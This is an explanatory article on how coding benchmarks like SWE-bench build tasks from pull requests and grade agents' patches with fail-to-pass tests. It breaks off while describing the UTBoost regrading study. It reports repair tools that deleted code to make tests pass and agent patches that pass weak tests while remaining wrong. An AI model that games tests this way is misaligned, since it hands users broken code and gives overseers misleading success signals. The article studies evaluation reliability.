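# Fail-to-pass unit tests in coding benchmarks: what they guarantee and how weakly they verify a fix

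## How pull requests become benchmark tasks

Coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, use fail-to-pass tests to decide whether an AI system has repaired a piece of software. These small automatic checks fail on the software as it stood before its developers made a particular fix, and pass once that fix is in. SWE-bench, a widely imitated benchmark released in October 2023, calls them the "primary signal for evaluation". The usual score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks on which an agent (an AI system that can read files, edit them and run commands) submits a change that passes every grading test. The value of a resolve rate depends on how well those tests separate right fixes from wrong ones, which depends in turn on where the tests come from.

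### Repositories, issues, pull requests and tests

A software project keeps its code in a repository, which holds the files and a record of every change made to them. Each recorded state is a commit, and a developer can restore the files to any earlier commit. On GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, an issue is a ticket in which somebody reports a bug or asks for a feature. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Other developers review the proposal, and automated checks run against it. If the project's maintainers are satisfied, they merge the changes into the project. The changes take the form of a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove.

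Pull requests often contain tests as well as code. A unit test is a short function that calls one part of the program with a known input and checks the outcome. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a tidy example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The developers repaired the function and added one line to their tests:

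`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

This line crashes on the old code, so the test fails. After the repair, the two sides match and the test passes. Developers keep such tests and rerun them after later changes to catch old bugs that return.

A pull request like this one provides a problem (the issue it closes), a solution, and a way to check the solution. SWE-bench uses the code change as the reference patch, the changes to test files as the test patch, and the state of the repository just before the fix as the base commit.

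### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from 12 repositories, which they chose from the most downloaded packages in PyPI, the public index of Python software. The 12 include Django (a framework for websites), scikit-learn (machine learning) and matplotlib (plotting). They chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained, with clearer rules for contributors and better tests. They then collected all 93,139 pull requests from these repositories.

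The first filter used only GitHub records. It kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the tests. A script found linked issues by scanning the title, description and commit messages for phrases such as "fixes #24", and found test changes by looking for a word like "test" or "testing" in the paths of edited files. Jimenez and colleagues took an edit to a test file as a sign that the contributor had probably written a test for the issue, which is a reasonable guess, but nobody read the tests to confirm it. The filter left 11,407 candidates.

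The second cut ran the code. For each candidate the pipeline did the following:

1. It reset the repository to the base commit and installed it.
2. It applied the test patch, ran the tests and saved the log.
3. It applied the reference patch on top, ran the same tests again and saved a second log.
4. It converted each log into a list of tests, each with the status pass or fail, and compared the two lists.

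A candidate was kept only if at least one test went from failing to passing. Failure to install or run alone generally eliminated about half of the candidates.

To keep the benchmark fair, Jimenez and colleagues also discarded any task whose first log contained an `ImportError` or an `AttributeError`. In Python these errors often mean that a test calls a function or class that doesn't exist until the developers' fix creates it. The issue seldom gives the new name, so even a capable programmer could not guess it.

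That left 2,294 tasks, about one in five of the candidates and 2.5% of the original pull requests. The tasks are spread unevenly across projects, with 850 from Django and 11 from Flask, a smaller web framework. Most of the team's manual work went into building the software environments for each release version of each project.

The pipeline's test command names the files that the test patch edits, so it runs every test in those files but not the rest of the project's test suite. It therefore won't detect when a patch breaks behavior that only other test files check.

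### What a finished task contains

| Part | Content | Does the agent receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Codebase | The repository at the base commit | Yes |
| Problem statement | Title and text of the issue or issues that the pull request resolved | Yes |
| Hints | Comments from before the pull request's first commit | Not in the original experiments |
| Reference patch | The developers' own code change | No |
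| Test patch | The developers' changes to test files | No |
| Fail-to-pass list | Names of the tests that the reference patch turned from fail to pass | No |
| Pass-to-pass list | Names of the tests that passed both before and after it | No |

The agent can read the tests already in the repository at the base commit, but not the new or changed tests or the discussion in which the developers settled on their solution.

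In the median task, the issue is 140 words long and the codebase has just under 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. The developers' fix typically changes one function and about 15 lines. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The mean number of fail-to-pass tests is 9.1 because a few tasks have very many, up to 1,633. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of tasks have at least two, which leaves about 60% with exactly one. One test function can hold several checks, so the count is a rough measure of thoroughness. Still, for most tasks the evidence that an agent fixed the reported problem comes from one function that a developer wrote to accompany a different patch. The other 50 or so tests check that code that already worked still works.

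### The grading rule

An agent submits a candidate patch. The sample submission in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* changes one line of SymPy so that the code catches one more type of error. To grade a candidate patch, the harness (the program that runs the evaluation) resets the repository to the base commit, applies the hidden test patch and then the candidate patch, runs the same test files as before and reads the log.

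The rule can be written in notation adapted from *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026). Let R be the codebase at the base commit, T the test patch, X the reference patch and C the candidate patch. R∘T is R after applying T, and exec(s, R) is the result of running test s on R, either P (pass) or F (fail).

- Fail-to-pass set: all s with exec(s, R∘T) = F and exec(s, R∘T∘X) = P.
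- Pass-to-pass set: all s with exec(s, R∘T) = P and exec(s, R∘T∘X) = P.
- The filter keeps the task if the fail-to-pass set is not empty.
- The grader accepts C if exec(s, R∘T∘C) = P for every s in both sets.

The candidate patch appears only in the last line. The developers' own patch determines both sets of tests beforehand, and any test that failed after that patch was applied is excluded from grading, whether or not it passed before.

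Scoring is all or nothing, so an agent that passes eight of nine fail-to-pass tests gets the same score as one that submits nothing. For example, one task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, was to fix a kind of section that came out wrongly formatted when a certain setting was on. A model found the right function but rewrote it to behave as if the setting were always on. The patch failed a test that builds the documentation with the setting off and compares the text, so it failed the task.

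The code that reads the test log contains further grading rules, and SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents the current version. A skipped pass-to-pass test does not lower the score, but a skipped fail-to-pass test counts as a failure. According to a comment in the code, a patch that caused every fail-to-pass test to skip would otherwise count as a full success. The harness also compares the log with the exit status of the test command, because a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines. A test missing from the log normally counts as a failure, but for six JavaScript projects outside the original Python set, any test that the log does not list as failed counts as a success. Besides the tests, the verifier therefore includes the script that runs them and dozens of log parsers, many written for a single project, and a mistake in any of these can change a grade.

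The meaning of "resolved" differs slightly between documents. The SWE-bench guide counts a task as resolved when "the patch made the required tests pass", which the harness checks directly. OpenAI made the stronger claim in 2024 that if the fail-to-pass tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". This is an inference from the tests to the issue, and its soundness varies from task to task.

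### One filter, two jobs

HumanEval, the standard coding benchmark of the time, consists mostly of self-contained problems that a few lines of code can solve. Changes to a real codebase of 400,000 lines are far harder to mark. Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, and comparing a patch with the developers' text would penalise correct solutions written differently. Running tests avoids both problems because it is automatic and judges only how the code behaves. Jimenez and colleagues also pointed out that the pipeline can run again on fresh pull requests, which gives new tasks that a model cannot have seen in training.

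*SWE-bench* concedes in its discussion that execution-based testing alone cannot guarantee reliable performance, since model-written code is often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human code. This mattered little at the time because the best model in the main experiment, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of tasks, or about 45, so wrongly accepted patches could hardly change the overall results. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, cites 65.4% for the top system on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that remained after OpenAI had software developers screen the set by hand. The quality of accepted patches matters much more at that level.

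The filter is used both to select tasks and to grade patches, and these uses require different things of the tests. Selection requires only one test whose result changes, which shows that the environment works, that the pull request changed the program's behaviour, and that someone wrote a test that detects the change. Grading requires tests that reject every wrong patch and accept every correct one, including patches that look nothing like the developers' own. Contributors wrote the tests to confirm their own change and keep it from being broken later, not to select tasks or grade other patches. They usually knew how the solution worked, and a reviewer could read the code alongside the test results.

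A scikit-learn task that OpenAI describes shows how a test can be good enough for selection but useless for grading. A user noticed that a method accepts a parameter called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether this was intended. In the pull request, the developers decided to retire the parameter and warn anyone who used it. Their test checks for a deprecation warning with one exact wording, including the version numbers. Only the new code gives this warning, so the task meets the filter's condition. But an agent will fail if it makes `copy` work as the user expected, or if it correctly guesses that a warning is needed but words it differently.

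Jimenez and colleagues excluded tasks with an `ImportError` or `AttributeError`, which shows that they had seen one form of this problem. This filter catches names that do not exist yet, but it misses unstated messages, default values and design decisions because tests that depend on those fail without raising either error.

### How later pipelines vary the filter

Later teams have kept the central requirement that at least one test go from fail to pass, but changed much of the rest of the method. ByteDance's team extended it to seven languages other than Python. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) automated it across 20 languages. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu et al., 2026) stayed with Python and focused on reducing the resources needed to collect tasks.

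| | SWE-bench | Multi-SWE-bench | SWE-rebench V2 | SWE-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | Files in the test patch | Full suite | Full suite | One fixed command per repository |
| States compared | Two | Three | Two, with three repeat runs | Two |
| Source of the task text | Issue | Issue | Issue | Language model |
| Further screening | Import and attribute errors | Regressions; manual checks | Unclear issues; unstable tests | Regressions; large patches |
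| Tasks kept | 2,294 | 1,632 | 32,079 | 2,308 |

*Multi-SWE-bench* tracks test results the most carefully. Its pipeline runs the full suite three times: on the base commit, with the test patch added, and with both the test patch and the fix added. In each run it records a test as passed, failed, skipped or none (missing from the log), where SWE-bench used only two statuses. The pipeline discards a pull request if any test passes with the test patch and then fails with the fix, since the fix may have broken something. It also discards a pull request if no test goes from failed to passed when the fix is added, or if a test has an odd sequence of results, such as passing on the base commit, missing from the log with the test patch, and failing after the fix. These rules left 2,456 candidates, which 68 annotators then cut to 1,632.

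For several C++ and Rust projects, the published statistics show an average of 0.0 tests that go from failed to passed, but dozens or even hundreds that go from "none" to passed. These figures seem inconsistent with the stated rule. The cause is probably compilation. In these languages, a test file that mentions a function which does not exist yet can stop the whole program from building, and then none of its tests produce a result. In such cases, the "failure" before the fix may show only that the code did not compile.

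Other changes concern the text that the agent reads. Badertdinov and colleagues have three language models judge each issue, and keep a task only if all three find the description adequate for writing a solution. This step reduced 41,349 tasks to 33,049. Three repeat runs then removed another 970 with unstable test results. Badertdinov and colleagues also compared the judges with the human annotations behind SWE-bench Verified. Their figures imply that a single model, using the prompt they adopted, caught about 10% of the issues that people had marked as underspecified. Requiring three approvals should catch more. Even a perfect judge of clarity would miss tests that check only a fraction of what a clear issue describes.

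Liang and colleagues replace the human-written issue with a problem statement that a language model writes from the code change and the failing tests. This should make the statement match the tests more closely, but it makes the task somewhat less realistic. The statement may also reveal the solution. Badertdinov and colleagues released a second collection of more than 120,000 tasks with model-written descriptions based on pull requests, and tested the method on 509 cases. A language-model judge found some leaked implementation detail in 23% of them and an explicit solution in 2.4%.

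SWE-Next also shows most clearly how much real development work the filter discards. Liang and colleagues ran tests on 102,582 pairs of commits, each pair showing a repository before and after a merged pull request. In 74.5% of pairs, the change did not improve test behaviour. Another 20.8% failed while the tests were running and 2.5% failed during setup, which left 2,308 tasks, or 2.2% of the pairs. Many of the rejected changes were good ones. The code formatter Black contributed 294 candidates and no tasks. One of its rejected pull requests made the program preserve line endings when it formats a file, but the only test that the pipeline could compare gave the same result before and after. The surviving tasks therefore come from a narrow set of changes, those where a developer wrote a test that the old code fails and the environment still builds years later.

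### From evaluation to training

In 2023 the filter was used only for evaluation. Jimenez and colleagues also released a training set of 19,000 issues with their pull requests, but they did not require tests for it because their model learned by imitating the developers' patches. Many newer collections are mainly for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a reward; here it earns the reward by passing the grading tests. SWE-rebench V2 provides tasks for this kind of training, and ByteDance's team published 4,723 training tasks alongside its benchmark. Liang and colleagues instead have strong models attempt the tasks, then train smaller models to imitate a selection of the passing runs. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.8% to 17.4%.

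A grading mistake distorts a score on a benchmark, but it does more harm in training because it rewards wrong behaviour or withholds reward from right behaviour. Badertdinov and colleagues expect some of these mistakes and attach warning labels to tasks, for instance where the tests rely on names that the issue never mentions. In a small trial, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the unflagged tasks within three attempts and 4% of the flagged ones.

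The filter also shapes training by excluding tasks that require no code change, since every task must have a test that fails at the base commit. Gloaguen and colleagues took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developers' fix in advance and gave agents the now outdated issue. The agents should have left the code alone, but the five models tested made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues think the likely cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change.

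## What a fail-to-pass test proves and what it leaves open

To be included in SWE-bench, a task must have at least one test t that fails on R∘T, the program with the developers' tests but not their fix, and passes on R∘T∘X, which has both. This condition concerns only those two programs.

If t always gives the same result on the same code, this shows that the task runs, at least on the machine used for the check, and that t distinguishes these two programs. It also shows that an empty patch will fail, because it leaves the program as R∘T. Without these guarantees, a benchmark could contain tasks that never start or that reward an agent for doing nothing.

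An agent's patch C creates a third program, R∘T∘C, which the fail-to-pass condition doesn't cover. A test checks only a handful of results, so this program can pass and still differ from the developers' version in many ways.

Let K be the set of correct patches, meaning those that do what the issue asks without breaking what already worked, and let G be the set of patches that the grading tests accept. A patch in G but not in K is a false acceptance, and a patch in K but not in G is a false rejection. The filter ensures that G contains the reference patch and excludes the empty one, but it puts no limit on either kind of error. It also doesn't ensure that the reference patch is in K. A benchmark relies on the maintainers who merged the patch for that.

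Adding a test can only shrink G. Extra tests can remove false acceptances but never false rejections, and they may create new false rejections if they require something the issue did not specify. Deleting or loosening tests has the opposite effect. A test suite that makes both kinds of error needs different tests, because adding more cannot fix the false rejections.

### An invented example: the length of February

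The following function and its tests are invented for illustration. The function returns the number of days in February:

```
def february_days(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return 29
    return 28
```

A user reports that it gives 29 days for 1900, which had 28. Under the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100, in which case it must also be divisible by 400. The developers put the full rule into the condition:

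`year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

They also add one test, which checks the year 1900. It fails on the old code and passes on the new, so the task qualifies. Two older tests, which check 2023 and 2024, become the pass-to-pass tests.

Suppose two agents attempt the task. Patch A adds a line that returns 28 if the year is exactly 1900. Patch B changes the condition to `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`, which leaves out the 400-year rule.

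| Year | Right answer | Original | Patch A | Patch B | Role in grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 28 | 29 | 28 | 28 | Fail-to-pass test |
| 2023 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | Pass-to-pass test |
| 2024 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | Pass-to-pass test |
| 2100 | 28 | 29 | 29 | 28 | None |
| 2000 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 28 | None |
| Wrong years from 1 to 2400 | | 18 | 17 | 6 | |

Both patches pass all three tests. Patch A repairs one of the 18 wrong years and leaves the other 17 wrong. Patch B repairs all 18 but breaks six years that used to be right, including 2000. Patch B has fewer wrong years than the original program, but a user who cares about recent dates might well prefer the original.

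A test for 2100 rejects patch A, and a test for 2000 rejects patch B. No test of a single year can reject both, because the patches never get the same year wrong. The 2100 test would be fail-to-pass, since the original code fails it, while the 2000 test would be pass-to-pass. So a weakness in either set of tests can let a wrong patch through.

Adding random tests is a slow way to find these faults. Testing a hundred randomly chosen years would miss patch A's fault about 49% of the time and patch B's about 78% of the time. Someone who knows the calendar rule needs to test only two well-chosen years.

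Patch A arguably does what the issue literally asks, since the issue mentions only 1900. Most programmers would still reject the patch, because they would read the report as one symptom of a missing rule. That reading is a judgement about what the user meant, and every claim that a patch is "wrong" rests on some judgement of this kind.

### Tests that fail for the wrong reason

Suppose the developers had also moved the calendar rule into a new function called `is_leap`, and their test file begins by importing it. The function does not exist at the base commit, so Python cannot load the file and every test in it counts as failing, including the old test for 2024, a year the code already handled correctly. Once the reference patch adds `is_leap`, all the tests pass and so meet the formal definition of a fail-to-pass test.

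Such a test can cause both false passes and false failures. If the file contained only the 2024 test, an agent could pass by adding an empty function named `is_leap` without fixing the bug. Another agent could fix `february_days` correctly and still fail because it did not guess the name `is_leap`.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Factory*, counted how often tests labelled fail-to-pass by an automated pipeline could not run at all before the fix. They used agents built on three language models to set up test environments for 671 issues from 12 repositories, in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. This produced 1,030 usable environments, with many issues appearing more than once. A script labelled a case fail-to-pass if the test command reported failure before the reference patch and success after it. Manual inspection of the logs confirmed 718 of the 778 cases the script labelled.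 In the other 60, or about 8%, the tests could not run before the fix, and Guo and colleagues call these cases "error2pass".

Guo and colleagues' main example comes from attrs, a Python library that helps programmers write classes. The reference patch added a function called `to_bool`, and the updated test file imported it by name. Before the patch, the import error stopped the test program while it was still collecting tests, so none ran. After the patch, all 21 passed. An agent that wrote the same function but named it `to_boolean` would have failed. Guo and colleagues recommend excluding such cases because they make models look less capable than they are. SWE-bench's rule against logs with an `ImportError` or `AttributeError` targets the same problem, but a pipeline that checks only whether the test command succeeded lacks this protection.

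The underlying mistake is to record "did not run" as "failed". It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and record it as "passed". *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic release check that approved software for about two weeks without running some of its own tests. On the recorded run, it ran neither of its two checks for false alarms and only six of its eight checks for consistency. It passed because it found no violations among the checks that had produced a result. The repair added a third value, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. *Multi-SWE-bench* makes a similar distinction by recording a missing test as "none".

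Jeon's repair also shows how a fail-to-pass check can be useful. Of the 11 new tests written for the repaired code, six failed on the old version, so only those six detect the defect. The check is easy to run and informative, but it doesn't show which other defects a test would catch.

Flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with no change to the code, break the assumption behind the guarantee. Suppose a test passes with probability p whatever the patch does. It then has a p(1 − p) chance of failing on one run before the fix and passing on one run after it. That is 25% for a test that passes half the time and about 5% for one that passes 95% of the time. A task can therefore enter the benchmark because of a test unrelated to the issue, which agents then pass or fail by chance. If the filter requires three failures before the fix and three passes after it, the 25% falls to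 about 1.6%.

Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem when they reused the SWE-bench tasks for *SWT-Bench*. In 311 of them, about one in seven, they either could not run the reference patch without errors or saw some of its own tests fail. Some Django tests occasionally received a server error from code that the patch had not changed. Sphinx's test tool blocked external programs that the setup needed, and slow SymPy tests timed out. Some of these failures may have come from the environment they used, so the original benchmark may not have had the same number. But in that environment, an agent would have had little chance of passing these tasks, however good its patch.

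### Running a line does not check it

A stable test that fails for the right reason can still leave most of a fix unchecked. Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Low coverage is a clear warning, because a test cannot find a fault in code it never runs, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the code is correct. In the February example, the tests for 2023 and 2024 run every line of the original function, take both branches and pass, even though the function is wrong for 18 other years.

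Mutation testing is a direct way to measure which faults tests detect. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a changed constant, a reversed condition or a missing function call. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Usually nobody knows the full set of real faults in a program, as Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) point out in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, so the method relies on artificial ones.

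In the February example, deleting `or year % 400 == 0` from the reference patch produces a mutant that behaves the same as patch B. Because this mutant passes all three existing tests, a developer would see that a test for the year 2000 is missing.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, used mutants to study how well coverage predicts a test suite's effectiveness. From the developers' own tests for five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines, they drew 31,000 random suites, with 1,000 at each fixed size from three tests upwards. For each suite they measured three kinds of coverage and two mutation scores. The first is the share of all mutants that the suite kills. The second counts only mutants in lines that the suite runs, so it measures how closely the tests check the code they reach.

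When suite size was ignored, coverage looked like a good guide for four of the five programs. Its rank correlation with the second score was between 0.50 and 0.84, where 1 means the two measures put the suites in the same order and 0 means no relation. In the fifth program, the database HSQLDB, the correlation was −0.35, so suites with higher coverage tended to kill a smaller share of the mutants in the code they ran.

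Larger suites tend to have both higher coverage and higher mutation scores, so Inozemtseva and Holmes then compared only suites with the same number of tests. The correlation between coverage and mutation score weakened in every program, usually to a low or moderate level. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than counting the lines that ran. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but is a poor target.

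One weakness of the study is how it excluded mutants that behave exactly like the original program. No test can kill these mutants, and identifying them by hand is slow, so Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant that survived the developers' full suite was one of them and excluded it. This removed 35% of the mutants in Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents. Some of these were probably real faults that the developers' tests missed, which are the faults most likely to produce false acceptances in a benchmark.

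Later results are mixed. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) describes a 2015 study that found a statistically significant correlation between coverage and the detection of real bugs, and a 2017 study in which only mutation testing, and only at the highest scores, had strong power to reveal faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) repeats the comparison for tests written by language models. When the models wrote tests for working code, coverage was moderately related to the number of real bugs caught. When the code already contained the bug, the relationship was weak however the suites were compared. The mutation score was more useful than coverage for comparing models.

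Both measures have a further limit for grading patches, because they describe only how well the tests check the developers' code. A very strict form of coverage requires a test for every combination of conditions in a decision. The February rule has three conditions, and only four combinations can occur. Tests for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024 cover all four, which is a perfect score on the reference patch. Patch A also passes all four tests. It treats 1900 and 2100 differently, while the developers' code treats them alike and so gives no reason to test both. A tool that makes small edits to the developers' code is also unlikely to produce patch A. These measures are good at finding untested parts of the developers' solution, but they can miss a mistake in an agent's patch that has no counterpart there.

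A mutation check is stricter than the fail-to-pass filter, which in effect tests against a single faulty version, the program as it stood before the fix. Peng, Tao and colleagues (2026) used a mutation check in *StatePortal* to build a benchmark for testing interactive software such as games. They planted single faults in the code behind each candidate task and dropped the pieces of code where their checks caught too few. In a pilot on the puzzle game 2048, the checks caught seven of eight faults.

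### Repair tools that satisfied weak tests

Researchers in automated program repair encountered false acceptance years before language models could edit a repository. GenProg, a repair tool for C programs, randomly deleted code or copied it from elsewhere in the same program. It ran the tests on each version, made new versions from the more successful ones, and stopped when every test passed. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

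Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the patches gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some of the tests had checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which usually means "no error". The other 18 bugs had a plausible patch, meaning one that gave the right output on all the test inputs, but only two of them had a correct patch.

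(SWE-Factory also grades by exit code, but it reads the code of the test runner, which reports failure when any comparison fails. Guo and colleagues checked 2,085 logs by hand and found no disagreement. The older tests read the exit code of the program under repair, which may end normally after printing nonsense.)

Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion, or to an early return or exit that skipped some code. Some of these patches introduced new security holes. They also wrote Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, which was slightly better than GenProg. They then reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, using corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed the faults. The incorrect patches no longer passed, and GenProg found no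 others.

Most of those bugs had a single failing test, as the median SWE-bench task does. A human developer fixing a bug knows what the program is for and does not delete a feature to make a test pass. Qi and colleagues concluded that a test suite good enough for human developers may not be enough for a machine with less context.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues tested whether repairs that pass one test suite also pass an independent one. They collected 998 faulty student versions of six short programs assigned in a university C course. The instructor had written one suite from the assignment's requirements, and the tool Klee generated most of the other by analysing a model solution. The repair tools GenProg and TrpAutoRepair used the instructor's tests to search for patches, which Smith and colleagues then ran against the other suite. The median patch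 passed every test used in the search but only 75% of the held-out ones. They call this overfitting, the machine-learning term for a solution that fits its training examples but fails on new ones.

They also reran the search with only a quarter, half or three quarters of the instructor's tests. The fewer tests the tools had, the worse their patches did on the held-out suite. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools tended to break more held-out tests than they fixed. This is a concern for benchmarks built on mature repositories, where nearly everything works at the base commit. The students also overfitted, and the tools did not do significantly better.

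These programs were tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, but high rates also appear elsewhere. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a study of C programs in which 73% to 81% of the tools' patches were overfitted.

These rates don't apply directly to coding agents. GenProg had no description of the bug and searched for patches using the same tests that later judged them. An agent on SWE-bench reads the issue but never sees the grading tests, so its wrong patches pass when they happen to behave correctly in the cases the tests cover. The older results apply more closely to reinforcement learning, where test results are used to train the model.

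*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018) splits the problem into incomplete fixes and regressions, which are faults in behaviour that used to work. Patch A is an incomplete fix and patch B introduces a regression. Tests for regressions are far easier to generate automatically. A tool can run the original function on 2000, record the answer 29 and require every patch to return it, which catches patch B. If the tool does the same for 2100, it records 29 again, but that answer is the bug, so the test would accept patch A and reject the correct repair. In experiments on 224 Java bugs, generated tests helped with regressions but did very little for incomplete fixes. Catching those requires knowing the right answer from a source other than the old program.

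### Judging tests by the same rule

In SWT-Bench, an agent receives an issue and a codebase, as in SWE-bench, but must write tests that reproduce the problem instead of a patch that fixes it. Mündler and colleagues use fail-to-pass status to judge these tests. An answer succeeds if at least one test fails on the original code and passes with the reference patch, and no test fails with the patch applied. The best system in their main comparison, a coding agent told to run its tests before submitting them, succeeded on 18.5% of 276 tasks.

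The rule suits the question they set out to answer, whether a test reproduces the reported bug, but it doesn't measure how thorough the test is. In the February example, a test for 1900 alone would get the same mark as one that checked every century. The rule also assumes the reference patch is correct. If the developers had made patch B's mistake, a test that correctly required 29 days for 2000 would count as a failure.

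Two tests can both meet the fail-to-pass rule but differ in thoroughness, so Mündler and colleagues added a second measure called change coverage. It takes the lines that the reference patch adds, changes or removes, excludes any that no test runs, and gives the share of the rest that the new tests run. The developers' own tests, which SWE-bench uses for grading, averaged 72.0%, so more than a quarter of these lines are checked only by older tests, if at all. Among generated tests that met the fail-to-pass rule, the average ranged from 35% to 77% depending on the method, so a test can meet the rule while running only a small part of the fix.

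They also tried using generated tests to filter patches. The agent wrote a fix and some tests for each issue, and they kept the fix only if it passed all of those tests and each test had failed or passed on the original code as expected. Of the fixes they kept, 47.8% were correct by SWE-bench's standard, more than double the agent's usual share. But the filter also rejected four out of five correct fixes. That may be a good trade for a developer who wants fewer bad suggestions to review, but it would make the filter a very poor way to score a benchmark.

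### How the errors affect the score

A resolve rate mixes false acceptances and false rejections into one number. Let r be the share of an agent's patches that are truly correct, a the chance that the tests accept a wrong patch, and b the chance that they reject a correct one. Correct patches that pass make up r(1 − b) of all attempts, and wrong patches that pass make up (1 − r)a. So

observed pass rate = r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a.

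A benchmark score can be close to the true rate of correct patches even when the tests misgrade individual patches, because the two kinds of error can cancel out. For example, if 60% of patches are correct (r = 0.6), 20% of wrong patches pass (a = 0.2) and 10% of correct patches fail (b = 0.1), then out of 100 patches, 54 of the 60 correct ones and eight of the 40 wrong ones pass. The score is 62%, close to the true 60%, but eight of the 62 passing patches (13%) are wrong and six of the 38 failing patches are correct.

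How well they cancel depends on the agent. In the table, a stays at 0.2 and b at 0.1, and only the true success rate changes.

| True success rate | Observed score | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 67% |
| 30% | 41% | 34% |
| 60% | 62% | 13% |
| 90% | 83% | 2% |

The score overstates the success rate of weak agents and understates that of strong ones. With these values, each ten-point gain in true success adds only seven points to the score, and a perfect agent would get 90%. As the top row shows, hard tasks are also risky in training because a model that rarely succeeds would receive two thirds of its rewards for wrong patches.

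In practice, a probably varies, because it depends on the kinds of mistakes in the wrong patches. Claude 2 resolved so few SWE-bench tasks that the tests can have accepted at most about 2% of its wrong patches. Most of its errors were easy to catch, since only 43% of its patches could be applied to the code, according to Jimenez and colleagues. Across the models they tested, most patches that applied but did not resolve the issue failed every fail-to-pass test. Newer agents find the right function and repair most of the problem, so their wrong patches probably look more like patch B, and weak tests are more likely to accept such patches.

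The values of a and b can also differ between two agents on the same benchmark, and this can reverse their ranking. Suppose a second agent is correct only 55% of the time, but its wrong patches pass more often than those of the agent above (a = 0.3) and its correct patches fail less often (b = 0.05). This might happen because it tends to write code the way the developers do. It would score 66%, four points more than the agent that is correct more often. The test results would not reveal this, because a wrong patch that passes every test produces the same log as a correct one.

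## Experiments that regrade accepted patches with stronger tests

Detecting a wrong patch that passes all of a benchmark's tests requires a new test. Several research teams have looked for such patches using the same basic method. They collect agents' patches that passed, add tests that the reference patch also passes, and count how many of the collected patches now fail. The agents don't attempt the tasks again, so any change in the scores comes from the grading. EvalPlus did this for HumanEval's short functions in 2023, and the experiments below extend the method to whole repositories.

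Extra tests can never raise the scores, so a fall does not show that the new tests are better. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that what matters is whether the patches the new tests reject are really faulty.

Suppose the original tests accepted N patches, the new tests reject k of them, and a share q of those rejected are wrong. Then at least kq/N of the accepted patches were wrong. Researchers can count k and N exactly, but q is a matter of judgement. The true share of wrong patches may be higher than kq/N, because the new tests miss faults too. They also cannot expose a mistake that is also in the developers' reference patch, since researchers discard every test that the reference patch fails.

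### UTBoost: new tests and a repaired parser

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to two subsets of SWE-bench, Verified and Lite. Lite is a set of 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes. GPT-4o wrote the new tests, given the issue, the developers' tests and an outline of the repository. It chose the three files most likely to need new tests, then the functions or classes within them, then the lines, and wrote tests to go there. It made 61 attempts per task, nearly all at settings that encourage varied output, at an average cost of $1.60.

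GPT-4o did not see the reference patch, which was used only afterwards for comparison. The new tests ran on both the developers' version and the agent's version, and any difference in the results marked the agent's patch as suspicious. Two authors then read the tests and patches and decided together whether the original tests were too weak.

One of these tasks comes from seaborn, a plotting library. Resolving the issue requires `PolyFit`, which fits a curve to points, to handle missing values in x or y. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the remaining counts differed. This code passes the developers' test, which has missing values in both x and y. It raises the error on the added test, which has missing values only in x.

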